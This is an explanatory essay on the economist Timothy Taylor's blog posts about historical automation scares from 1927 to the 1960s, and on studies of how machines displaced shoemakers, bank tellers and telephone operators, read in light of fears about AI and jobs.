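# Timothy Taylor on past fears of automation and what they say about AI

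## Taylor's blog and his argument in outline

Timothy Taylor is an American economist who edits an academic journal and writes Conversable Economist, a blog for general readers. Since 2014 he has sometimes used the blog to collect old warnings that machines would soon put people out of work and compare them with current ones. Such warnings are one form of automation anxiety, the public worry that machines will take away work, wages or the value of skills. Taylor argues that technology has repeatedly displaced and harmed particular workers over about two hundred years without leaving whole countries short of jobs, and that people who expect a different result from artificial intelligence (AI) should be able to explain why. He also grants that the past cannot settle what will happen next.

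His main job is managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which is free to read online. According to *Timothy Taylor*, an undated Stanford University profile, he has held the post for 36 years, and the American Economic Association's *Journal of Economic Perspectives* page still listed him in August 2026. Heidi Williams of Dartmouth College holds the separate post of editor. Taylor has also written an introductory textbook and won teaching awards, but he remarked in *From the Desk of the Managing Editor* (2012) that editing counts as neither teaching nor research. He is very well read on automation, but the research in his posts is almost always other people's.

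Taylor began his blog, Conversable Economist, in 2011. In *Achieving Disagreement* (2015), he repeats his original aim of passing on things from the "eclectic reading list" that comes with working as an editor. The blog's name comes from the philosopher David Hume, who thought of himself as an ambassador from the learned world to the "conversable" one, as Taylor explains in the blog's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

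Taylor's posts about automation on Conversable Economist began with *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), on the fears of 1964, and *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). In March 2016 he published a second post titled *Automation and Job Loss*, on the fears of 1927, and that August he wrote about the economist Wassily Leontief's 1982 warning. He followed these with a May 2019 post on whether "this time" is different, *Worries about Automation and Manufacturing Job Loss from 1940* (2020), *Telephone Operators* (2024) and *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026).

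Taylor states his opinions briefly. In his annual report for 2012 (Conversable Economist, 2013), he wrote that every post should offer facts, background or analysis that readers might not have seen elsewhere, and that his own views show in what he chooses to read, write about and reproduce. The March 2016 post is typical in its proportions, with five notes of background, twelve paragraphs from a speech by the US Secretary of Labor, and two closing sentences of judgement.

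Taylor's argument is slightly hard to pin down because much of any given post is other people's material, and his own position appears in brief remarks scattered over a dozen years. A reader who goes through the posts in order finds one alarm after another that turned out mostly wrong, but Taylor chose them already knowing how each had turned out.

### A well-worn conversation

Taylor comes closest to stating his full argument in the imaginary dialogue that opens his May 2019 post on Conversable Economist. A "concerned person" says that information technology and AI will threaten lots of jobs. A "skeptical person" replies that developed economies have gone through extraordinary changes in technology for a couple of centuries, and that new jobs have appeared as old ones disappeared. The concerned person answers that this time seems different. The skeptic responds that every time is different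 in its details, but the number of jobs shows no downward pattern over two centuries or over the last few decades.

The concerned person then argues that AI seems to replace workers differently from the way assembly lines replaced artisans or combine harvesters replaced farm hands. The skeptic concedes that this time may be different, since nobody can prove that a future event will not be. But the skeptic says the evidence that technology shifts people between jobs is clear-cut, while the evidence that it causes permanent job loss for the population as a whole is "nonexistent". The concerned person repeats that the current wave seems different, and the skeptic replies that they will have to see how the next decade or two unfolds.

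Taylor calls this conversation "well-worn", and he had been having it himself. In the 2014 post on Conversable Economist, he writes that when he meets people who expect technology to decimate jobs, he sometimes mentions the 1960s government commission that studied the same fear. They usually dismiss it at once, saying that modern computers and robots are a totally different situation.

The concerned person says "seems different" three times but never explains what about AI would stop new jobs from appearing. The skeptic never makes a forecast. The exchange is a stalemate, and Taylor appears to see it that way, because he spends the rest of the post on two research articles. These contain the concrete accounts of how technology's effects on work may have changed that the concerned person doesn't give. The skeptic's views should therefore not simply be read as Taylor's, although they are close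 to what he writes in his own voice elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

With the remarks from the other posts added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology has been changing how people work for about two centuries.
2. Particular jobs shrank or vanished as it did so.
3. Total employment did not trend downward over the same period.
4. A claim that some new technology will cause permanent mass job loss therefore needs strong reasons of its own.

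Steps 1 to 3 are observations, which evidence can confirm or correct. For step 2, Taylor's 2026 examples in Conversable Economist include the 350,000 telephone switchboard operators of 1950, whose job "just went away", and the village blacksmiths, who by 1900 were too few for the US census to count as a separate occupation. Step 4 is an inference. It does not rule out mass job loss, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts it.

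Step 3 needs care because Taylor supports it with different measures in different places. In the 2019 dialogue he uses the number of jobs, which can rise simply because the population rises. In the posts of 2014 and August 2016 he uses the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Neither measures hours per worker, which have fallen a great deal. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, cite an estimate that the average employee in the highly industrialised Western economies worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. Taylor knows this, and in March 2016 he counted a shorter working week among the things automation had helped to bring about. But he denies that automation led to a "jobless dystopia".

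In step 4, a long run of similar outcomes is a good guide to the future only while their cause still operates. If jobs came back each time by luck, the record is weak evidence about the next time. The inference therefore requires an explanation of why they came back.

### Losing a job and running out of work

Suppose a factory employs 100 people to make something by hand, then buys a machine that 30 people can run. The other 70 are displaced workers, meaning people who lose a particular job because a machine or new method takes it over, whatever happens to total employment. If other employers in the town hire 70 more people over the next year, total employment returns to its earlier level. But some of those jobs may go to school-leavers and some may pay less, so many of the original 70 can be worse off for life even though total employment has recovered.

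Technological unemployment arises when machines save labour faster than new uses for labour appear across a whole town or country. John Maynard Keynes gave much the same explanation for the slump of 1930. He wrote that technical efficiency had been rising faster than the economy could absorb the labour it freed, and he expected the problem to pass.

Economists do not use the term "technological unemployment" consistently. Küsters and Schneider examined all 153 articles that mention it in twelve leading economics journals, and reported in *What is Technological Unemployment* (2025) that most definitions are brief and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies it to particular types of worker whose skills new methods have made redundant, while a much-cited 2002 article by Fabien Postel-Vinay applies it only to the overall level of unemployment. Writers also differ on whether the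 unemployment has to be permanent. Küsters and Schneider point out that the same finding, such as an occupation losing its work after a machine arrived, can therefore count as proof of technological unemployment or as no evidence for it. Some of the stalemate in Taylor's dialogue may come from this, with one speaker thinking of the 70 and the other of the town.

In his 2019 post, Taylor describes a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates three effects. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over workers' tasks, as with the 70 lost jobs. The productivity effect raises demand for labour because cheaper production leaves customers or owners with more money, and when they spend it, other businesses need staff. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when technology creates new tasks for people, such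 as maintaining the machine or selling a product that nobody could make before. Total demand for labour can go up or down, depending on the sizes of the three effects.

Küsters and Schneider find that parts of this framework resemble the arguments of the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who wrote in 1803 that building and maintaining machines takes labour and that cheaper goods raise demand. Say also thought that machines spread slowly enough for governments to support people with public works in the meantime. That remedy depends on how fast machines spread, and the productivity effect depends on people spending the savings, and so on aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services in an economy. The framework does not guarantee that jobs return. Taylor quotes a slogan from the 1960s commission, that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but adds that whether this will remain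 true is controversial.

### The Luddites and the longer history

People who worry about machines and jobs are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. Taylor gives the Luddites only one sentence in his posts on the theme from 2014 to 2024. In the August 2016 post on Conversable Economist, while describing how Leontief's essay begins, he writes that hand-weavers banded together to destroy machines that were automating the textile industry.

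In the same post, Taylor recommends an article by Mokyr and colleagues from the journal he edits. They think later accounts have greatly exaggerated the role that fear of being replaced by machines played in the riots. The riots started in Nottingham, where workers objected mainly to low wages and working practices. In Lancashire, the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Yorkshire fits the popular picture best, because the croppers, who finished woollen cloth, were well organised and clearly meant to slow mechanisation. They also note that critics of the early factories complained about long hours, which does not fit well with a fear of too little work.

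Mokyr and his co-authors sort the anxieties of the past 250 years into three kinds. The first is that machines will replace labour on a large scale, causing technological unemployment and more inequality, at least for a time. The second is moral. In the nineteenth century people feared that factory routine would dehumanise workers, and more recently some have feared that having no work would do so. The third is the opposite worry, that the great age of invention is over and growth will be too slow. All three tend to surface when the economy is doing badly. Taylor's posts deal almost entirely with the first.

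Economists of the Industrial Revolution disagreed about whether machinery reduced the demand for labour, and David Ricardo, the most eminent of them, changed his mind. In 1819 he told Parliament that it did not. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* conceding that it could. He reasoned that employers pay wages out of a fund of capital, so money spent on building a machine is not available to pay workers, and employment can fall even while profits rise. He still opposed restricting machinery, because he expected that to drive capital abroad. Mokyr and colleagues cite Ricardo as a warning to modern forecasters, a brilliant man who was "terribly wrong". That is a little harsh, since by their own account he thought machinery would reduce the demand for labour only under restrictive conditions and expected demand to recover in the long run.

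Their evidence supports Taylor on the main point, since they find no large-scale technological unemployment during the Industrial Revolution. The record on wages is much worse. Factories wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting quite rapidly after 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory pay rose. They cite one estimate that British real wages grew by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. By many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity. All four steps of Taylor's argument can hold through a period like that, so the argument offers little reassurance to people living through one.

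The article also explains why the jobs came back. Early machines could take over only a limited range of human activities, and they raised the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products, and whole industries grew around them. Writing for the LSE Business Review, the three authors add that people who predict unemployment often overlook new products because they consider only cheaper ways of making existing things.

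The weakness in extending the record to AI is that the early machines had a limited range. The authors note that those machines could not reason, compare, compute or read, and they found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different if AI kept improving. They still judged lasting mass unemployment highly unlikely, because of the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, there would not be enough machine time for every task, so it would make economic sense to leave people the tasks where the machines' advantage was smallest. This is a reason to expect that people will have useful work, but it doesn't establish what that work will pay, and the authors thought that some classes of workers might need their wages topped up through redistribution.

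## What was feared in 1927, 1940 and the 1960s, and what followed

The earliest twentieth-century alarm about automation that Taylor has collected came from James J. Davis, the US Secretary of Labor. In September 1927 the *Monthly Labor Review* printed his speech "The Problem of the Worker Displaced by Machinery", much of which Taylor reproduces in a March 2016 post on Conversable Economist. Davis had started out as an iron puddler, working at a furnace, and he spoke with some feeling about skilled men who lost their trades.

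Davis cited automatic machinery that produced 41 times as much of one type of bottle per worker as the old hand methods, and needed no skilled glass-blowers. A week before the speech, he had watched a new steel-rolling process start up with six times the capacity of the one it replaced. He accepted that new industries had always absorbed displaced workers in the long run, citing the sewing machine, which had eventually provided a living for thousands more seamstresses. But he worried that machinery was now arriving faster than new industries, and asked whether it would create "a permanent jobless class".

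Davis only asked the question, though, and told his audience that the situation called for thought, not alarm. He wanted some way of looking after the people put out of work by new machines, but no limits on the machines themselves. He also believed that recent restrictions on immigration had prevented something much worse. Taylor thinks Davis arrived at what many economists have traditionally seen as the right policy, but counts the speech among past concerns that turned out to be overblown. That is slightly unfair, because Davis predicted that the adjustment would be painful, but not that it would be permanent.

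### The Depression as an objection

Taylor notes that unemployment was 3.9% in 1927. That figure is a later estimate, because the government did not regularly survey unemployment until 1940. People at the time did not feel that jobs were plentiful, and the country was in a mild recession from late 1926 to late 1927. In February 1928, an editorial in *The New Republic* blamed much of the current unemployment on rising productivity rather than the business cycle (quoted in *The new industrial revolution and wages*). Later that month, the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands" (cited in History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*).

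The Great Depression began in 1929, and by 1933 about a quarter of the American labour force was out of work. This is an obvious objection to calling these fears a false alarm, and Taylor's post doesn't discuss it.

Most economists explain the Depression as a collapse in total spending. Waves of bank failures destroyed deposits and shrank the money supply, and the Federal Reserve did too little to stop them. The gold standard spread the slump between countries and discouraged central banks from fighting it. Economists still argue about how much each of these causes mattered, but few think machines mattered much. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, whereas it would have held up if machines had taken over the work of the people laid off.

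The end of the decade is harder to explain this way. By 1939 the production index that *Time* magazine quoted had climbed back to 120, close to its 1929 peak of 126, yet around 9 million people were unemployed. *Time* attributed this largely to the roughly 500,000 new workers who entered the labour market each year. Over ten years that adds up to 5 million, which leaves many people unaccounted for, and higher output per worker is the obvious explanation for much of the rest. Fledderus and Van Kleek, in a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, also observed that employment lagged behind production after 1933 and that people increasingly talked about "technological unemployment".

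Machines contributed to unemployment in 1939, because fewer workers could make everything the country had made in 1929. But the economy had also gone ten years without growing, which was very unusual. With normal growth, the same machines would have left far fewer people out of work.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) blamed that year's slump partly on machines and partly on the world's banks, which he wrote were keeping interest rates from falling as fast as they should.

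Keynes's essay is mainly about life a hundred years later. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030 if there were no major wars or large increase in population. People would still want some work to be content, so they might share what was left in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He feared the adjustment to so much leisure more than any shortage of jobs.

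The income forecast has held up well in rich countries, but the forecast about hours has not. The American working week kept shrinking until about 1970 and has changed fairly little since. Econlib's *AI Technology and Work* gives official 2024 averages of 34.2 hours for all workers and 42 for full-time workers.

The economist Bibow, whose work the Bureau of Labor Statistics has summarised, offers six possible reasons why people don't work less. They may prefer more consumption to more leisure. Their hobbies may cost more than the conversation and contemplation Keynes had in mind. They may care about keeping up with others, or enjoy work more than people used to. Inequality may have left basic needs unmet, and entrepreneurs keep developing new things that people want to buy.

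The last of these matters most for jobs. Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their basic needs and then turn to other things. But if people want new goods as well as cheaper old ones, the labour that machines save can be used to make the new goods.

### Cigars and factory jobs in 1940

In February 1940 the *New York Times* published an article by Louis Stark on whether machines displaced men in the long run. In his 2020 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor points out that the headline already described this as an "old argument".

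Stark's best example was the cigar industry, which employed 112,000 wage earners in 1921. A machine with four operators cut the labour needed by 62% and saved at least $3 per thousand cigars. According to the estimate Stark gave, the machines had put 44,000 hand workers out of work by 1935 and created 17,000 new jobs, most of them unskilled.

These figures fit together suspiciously well. If a machine cuts labour by 62%, making the same number of cigars takes 38% of the original 44,000 workers, or about 17,000. Either the estimate was calculated this way, or cheaper cigars did not lead smokers to buy many more of them. Either way, the figures don't show the industry growing enough to rehire the workers it displaced. The other 27,000 would have had to find work elsewhere during a depression.

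Steelworkers had a similar problem from 1926, when steelmakers began installing continuous strip mills. These mills replaced the teams who passed sheets between rollers by hand, and were very likely the kind of machine that had impressed Davis. *The Big Morgue*, an account from 1939, describes 1,200 displaced workers in New Castle, Pennsylvania, who asked their company for jobs at its new strip mill. The company could take at most 20% of them.

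Stark also quoted Corrington Gill, an official at the federal work-relief agency, who doubted that factories would provide more jobs unless production rose substantially or working hours fell further. Gill therefore did not expect factories to absorb the growing labour supply. Taylor thinks Gill was wrong in the short term, because war production soon raised factory employment sharply, but more right in the long run than he could have imagined. The number of manufacturing jobs changed little from the 1950s to about 2000 and then dropped, which Taylor attributes to a "hard-to-decompose mixture of technology and trade". Total employment grew enormously over the same years.

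Taylor could have been kinder about Gill's short-term forecast, because Gill had made an exception for a substantial gain in production, which the world war provided. The forecast is also a useful contrast with the general alarms because it was about one part of the economy. Even if factories stopped adding jobs, the country as a whole could still add them.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

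The US economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961, and unemployment rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961. Taylor begins his 2014 post on Conversable Economist with these figures. In February 1961 *Time* ran a story called "The Automation Jobless", about the 5.4 million people then out of work. It reported that nobody had separated the jobs lost to automation from those lost to the general fall in business, but that many labour experts blamed automation. They worried more that new industries, which had once hired far more people than they displaced, now had few jobs for the unskilled.

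That May, in the speech in which he proposed sending a man to the moon, President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years, particularly in places where technology had caused chronic unemployment.

Some predictions from this period were much bolder. According to a history of the debate in The American Interest, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 of unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", and the economist Herbert Simon said in 1956 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could. In 1964, 35 intellectuals, activists and technologists told President Johnson in a letter that machines already produced more than Americans could consume, and called for a guaranteed income. More cautious people divided into "structuralists", who thought automation was the main cause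 of unemployment, and "expansionists", who blamed weak demand.

In August 1964, with unemployment down to about 5%, President Johnson signed a law creating a commission to study the effects of automation. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

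### The commission's reasoning

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress sided firmly with the expansionists in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It reasoned that when workers produce more per hour, fewer of them are needed for the same output, and when the labour force grows, more people need jobs. To keep unemployment steady, output must therefore grow by about as much as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell slowly, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year just to stop unemployment rising.

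Output grew by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 but by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Technological change had sped up a little. Output per hour in the private economy had risen by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% in the previous 35 years, but excluding farming, the rate had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission saw no sharp break in this, and output growth of just over 4.5% a year since 1960 had been enough to reduce unemployment despite the faster technological change.

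The commission explained who ended up without work by picturing the labour force as a queue, with the people employers wanted most at the front. Total demand determines how far along the queue employers hire. Each person's place depends on schooling, skill, age and racial discrimination, and a new machine can send someone to the back by making a skill worthless. In this account, technology strongly affected which workers lost their jobs but had very little effect on how many people were unemployed.

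If the structuralists were right that the unskilled had become unemployable, a boom should have helped educated workers and left the rest behind. Instead, during 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6% to 5.9%, while the rate for college graduates fell from 1.5% to 1.4%. The least educated gained the most, even relative to their starting rate. This is only one year of data, but it was the best evidence the commission had.

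The commission's main proposals were for:

- public service jobs for people who could not find other work, beginning with about 500,000 full-time posts at a cost of perhaps $2 billion
- a floor under family income, possibly through a "negative income tax" that would pay cash to families below a set level
- 14 years of free public education, with retraining available throughout life
- a national computerised system for matching people to jobs
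- permanent help with moving for families stranded in declining areas

In comments added to the report, three members who were union leaders regretted its lack of urgency, while two who were business executives thought it gave technology too little credit. Taylor says that the report's description of the problem sounds modern and that its remedies sound "fairly extreme" by the standards of 2014. He guesses that many economists could still accept most of the analysis, although they would say more about inequality and less about stimulating demand.

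Unemployment was 4.0% when the members finished writing the report and 3.8% when they released it in February 1966. Taylor concludes that the fear of the early 1960s was unfounded.

Wassily Leontief, who would issue his own warning in 1982, was much less impressed. Reviewing the report in The New York Review of Books that December, he complained that the commission had defined the disease as bad fiscal policy, which made good fiscal policy the cure by definition. The commission wrote that if unemployment crept up in future, public policy would be at fault, not technological change. Leontief had a point, since it is hard to think of any unemployment figure that could have proved this claim wrong.

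Leontief asked readers to think about horses, of which the United States had 20 million in 1910. Their numbers had long been rising, their feed was improving and their working hours were falling. A commission of horses in 1907 would have expected these trends to continue and recommended more spending to keep every horse employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs, because farmers with more money would have bought tractors. The real commission's remedy also works only as long as extra spending leads employers to hire people. It did in 1965, but the commission gave no reason why it always would.

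### What the unemployment rate can prove

Taylor usually tests an old alarm by looking at what happened to unemployment afterwards. This test is less decisive than it looks, because alarms tend to come when the economy is weak. The history in The American Interest describes a debate that followed the business cycle, with fears of joblessness in slumps and speculation about excessive leisure in booms. Davis spoke during a mild recession, Stark wrote when millions were still out of work, and *Time* ran its story in the last month of a recession. If people raise the alarm near the bottom of a slump, unemployment will usually be lower five years later, whatever effect machines have. The fall from 7.1% to 3.8% is evidence against the idea that automation would prevent a recovery, but much weaker evidence about the effects of automation over a longer period.

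It also came too early to test the fear of computers. By the mid-1960s the country had only about 16,000 of them, and the first industrial robot, which General Motors put to work in 1961, failed to catch on because labour was plentiful and the machine was expensive. Studies for the commission suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach commercial use and another five to have much effect on the economy. According to the same history, automation began to do serious harm to American industry only after the recession of 1973–74, by which time the public had lost interest in the subject. Unemployment averaged about 8.5% in 1975, while the commission's projections had assumed 3% for that year. Most of that rise came from an oil shock and a severe recession, so neither it nor the low rate of 1966 shows whether technology causes unemployment.

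The unemployment rate also misses many people besides those who have stopped looking for work. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point that year. The number of people working in farming fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and the commission could only guess how many of those who stayed had too little to do. Hidden joblessness can't fully justify the alarmists' fears, though, because the share of adults in the labour force rose by about five percentage points between the mid-twentieth century and the late 2010s. That overall figure combines a large increase among women with earlier retirement among men, so it could still hide many men who left work sooner than they wanted to.

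The government cut taxes in early 1964 and then greatly increased spending on the war in Vietnam, which helped bring unemployment down to 3.4% by the end of the decade. The war cannot explain all of the improvement, since the rate had already dropped from 7.1% to about 5% by August 1964, before the main build-up of troops. But the commission did not believe that the economy had adjusted by itself. It blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on "passive public policy" and wanted the government to keep managing demand for as long as productivity kept rising. In the 1930s, when there was far less support of this kind, full employment did not return for more than ten years, until a world war restored it.

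## How jobs were replaced and who bore the cost

Economists can't tell from the national unemployment rate how other work replaced the jobs that machines took over, or whether the people who lost those jobs got any of that work. They have had to study individual tasks and occupations instead. Taylor has written about several of these studies, some of which support his view better than others.

### The three effects in hours of work

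*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects that Taylor described on Conversable Economist in May 2019. An invented example shows how these effects can combine to create more work or less.

Suppose people in a town spend 1,000 hours a week making clothes by hand, and a new machine replaces 600 of those hours. Clothes become much cheaper, so customers buy more of them and spend what they save at other businesses, which adds 450 hours of work. Maintaining the machine and designing new styles for it adds another 250. The town now has 1,100 hours of work, 100 more than before.

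Now suppose the machine costs almost as much to run as the workers it replaced. It still replaces 600 hours of human work, but prices barely fall, so extra spending adds only 100 hours and new tasks add 150. The town is left with 650 hours of work, 350 fewer than before.

Acemoglu and Restrepo think "so-so technologies" threaten jobs more than brilliant ones do, because they displace just as many people while saving very little money. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human staff but which most people consider poor.

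To see how the balance had changed in the United States, they estimated what moved the total wages paid by private employers, per head of population, in two periods. The main results, as average changes per year, were:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

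In the first period, new tasks made up for almost all the displacement. In the second, displacement was larger and new tasks created less work, and the gap reduced the demand for labour by about 10% over the thirty years. Manufacturing did worst, with displacement of about 1.1% a year.

The worse balance between displacement and reinstatement after 1987 gives the concerned person in Taylor's dialogue the specific argument they lacked. But it accounts for only about 0.3 of the roughly 1.2 percentage point slowdown in total wage growth, while slower productivity growth accounts for nearly 0.9. On these figures, the main trouble was that technology raised output too slowly, which doesn't fit well with the fear that machines are becoming too capable. Demand for labour still grew over the period as a whole, although it had roughly stagnated since 2000.

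The estimates are also indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo had no record of actual tasks. They looked at the share of each industry's income that went to workers. Where it fell by more than wages and the cost of capital could explain, they counted the difference as displacement, and where it rose, they counted reinstatement. This assumes competitive markets. If companies gained the power to charge more, or workers lost the power to bargain, the method would record some of the result as automation. The estimates were consistent with other measures of automation and new tasks, which gives them some support, but they are too rough to rely on to the second decimal place.

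### Making shoes in the 1890s

A record of the tasks exists for one period, the late nineteenth century. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery had affected labour, before the people who knew the old methods died. His agents compared pairs of producers making the same article, one by hand and one by machine, and noted how long every task took. The report, published in 1899, was so detailed that Wright thought nobody could add it all up. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised it and analysed 610 of the pairs in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

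The agents listed 72 tasks for making 100 pairs of men's laced shoes by hand and 173 for making them in a factory, 80 of which used steam power. A traditional shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a wooden form for each pair, which took nearly an hour. The factory bought standard forms and used them for thousands of pairs, but it also needed people to fire the steam engine, match the finished shoes and box them for shipment.

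Across all the products, the tasks that factories abandoned had taken up 3.0% of working time under hand methods, while the new tasks took up 15.8% under machine methods. In his 2019 post, Taylor cites the conclusion that the new share was "five times larger" as evidence of a powerful reinstatement effect.

The two percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of very different totals. On average, machine methods cut the time needed to make something to about a seventh, so work that took 100 hours by hand took roughly 14 by machine. The abandoned tasks had taken 3 of the 100 hours, and the new tasks took a little over 2 of the 14. For the same quantity of goods, the new tasks therefore added fewer hours than were lost with the abandoned ones, and machines saved far more hours on the tasks that continued.

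Output therefore had to grow about sevenfold to keep the amount of work the same. It must have grown more, because the manufacturing workforce expanded enormously. Atack and colleagues describe the productivity effect as enormous, although they lack detailed figures for output and their products were not a random sample. The study supports Taylor's claim that mechanisation went along with more jobs. But the growth in jobs came mostly from people buying far more goods, and new tasks contributed much less than the quotation suggests.

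The new jobs mostly went to different people. An artisan had made a whole product and run a small business, while the typical factory worker did a single task that was quick to learn. Blacksmiths who could not compete with factory-made ploughs and tools turned to repairs or closed their shops. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023), a later paper on the same data, found that powered machinery reduced the skill that manufacturing work required. Semi-skilled and unskilled workers replaced craftsmen, and a smaller number of mechanics maintained the machines. A calculation of the three effects does not show this change in who did the work, because it adds up the demand for labour without tracking workers from one job to the next.

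### Bank tellers and cash machines

The number of bank tellers held steady or even rose slightly as cash machines spread, according to figures collected by the economist James Bessen. In a 2015 post on Conversable Economist, Taylor wrote that he would have guessed the number fell. President Obama had used cash machines in 2011 as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the country grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000, according to the economics blog econlife (2015).

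Bessen's explanation is that cash machines let a bank run a branch with fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. He also says tellers spent less time handling cash and more time helping customers with other financial problems. Taylor adds that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s.

The growth in bank branches didn't quite make up for the fall in tellers per branch, though people often cite it as though it did. By Bessen's figures, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell by about a third between the late 1980s and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by about 40%. Together, these changes imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches (2/3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.93).

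Having more branches with fewer tellers in each doesn't by itself explain why the number of tellers rose, and the other explanations don't either. If banks kept some tellers to sell loans or solve problems, the figure for tellers per branch already includes them. If looser rules led banks to open more branches, the 40% increase in branches already includes those. The extra tellers may have worked outside the cities or in credit unions, or the figures from different sources may not match.

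The longer trend makes the cash machine look less harmless. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970. If there were 500,000 by 1985, banks added about 200,000 in those fifteen years, when cash machines were still fairly rare, but only 27,000 in the next seventeen years. Banking may have been growing fast enough to hide the loss of jobs to the machines.

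After that, the number of tellers began to fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 in its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 552,860 in the 2004 edition and 607,960 in the 2007 edition, but only 544,150 in the 2011 edition, so the number had already dropped by a tenth four years before Taylor's post. By May 2023 the count was 340,820. The latest figure, for 2025, is 339,200, 44% below the 2007 count, and the bureau expects the number to fall to 294,500 by 2035.

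David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that smartphones caused the decline in teller jobs that cash machines had not. The official explanation for the decline is similar. As customers deposit cheques by phone and bank online, fewer of them visit a teller and banks close branches. Cash machines took over part of a teller's job while banks still depended on branches, whereas phones let many customers do without a branch.

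Smartphones can hardly explain most of the 64,000 jobs lost by 2011, because the first iPhone went on sale only in 2007 and the country had also been through a banking crisis. They are a much better explanation for the 200,000 or so jobs lost afterwards.

In closing lines reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Oks calls the story of the cash machine "a comforting narrative" and only the first half of what happened to tellers, which seems right. Taylor's lesson still holds that nobody can predict employment in an occupation just by asking whether a machine can do its main task. But it applies in both directions, because an occupation that survives one machine may still be lost to a later one.

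### What happened to telephone operators

Figures for an occupation don't show what happened to the people in it. The best evidence comes from telephone operators, who once connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed mechanical switching and dial telephones in over half its network.

AT&T replaced telephone operators with dial service one city at a time, which created something close to an experiment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates for nearly 3,000 cities, 332 of which had switched by 1940. Even similar places could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used the census to compare young women in cities before and after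 the switch with young women in cities that had not switched. They focused on cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once.

The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch. That removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T recruited most of its operators. Because operators usually stayed only a few years, the change may have eliminated what would have been a first job for 10% or 15% of some age groups.

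Yet the young women who came along later were about as likely to be working as they would have been otherwise. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, or waitresses, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, although they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

The recovery is surprising, because dial telephones look rather like a so-so technology. They saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, and AT&T usually raised its prices when it introduced them, so the productivity effect was tiny. Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery came from employers finding new uses for the available workers, since most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. But in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell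 after the switch, which fits the 1966 commission's view that displaced workers need strong aggregate demand.

The women already working as operators did worse. To follow them through marriage and changes of name, Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees that people had compiled on a genealogy website. They then compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later:

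- operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in cities that had not
- those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all
- those still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation

Many operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, so the 8 points represent about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. The losses were concentrated among women who had made a career of operating.

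Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 government survey of 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

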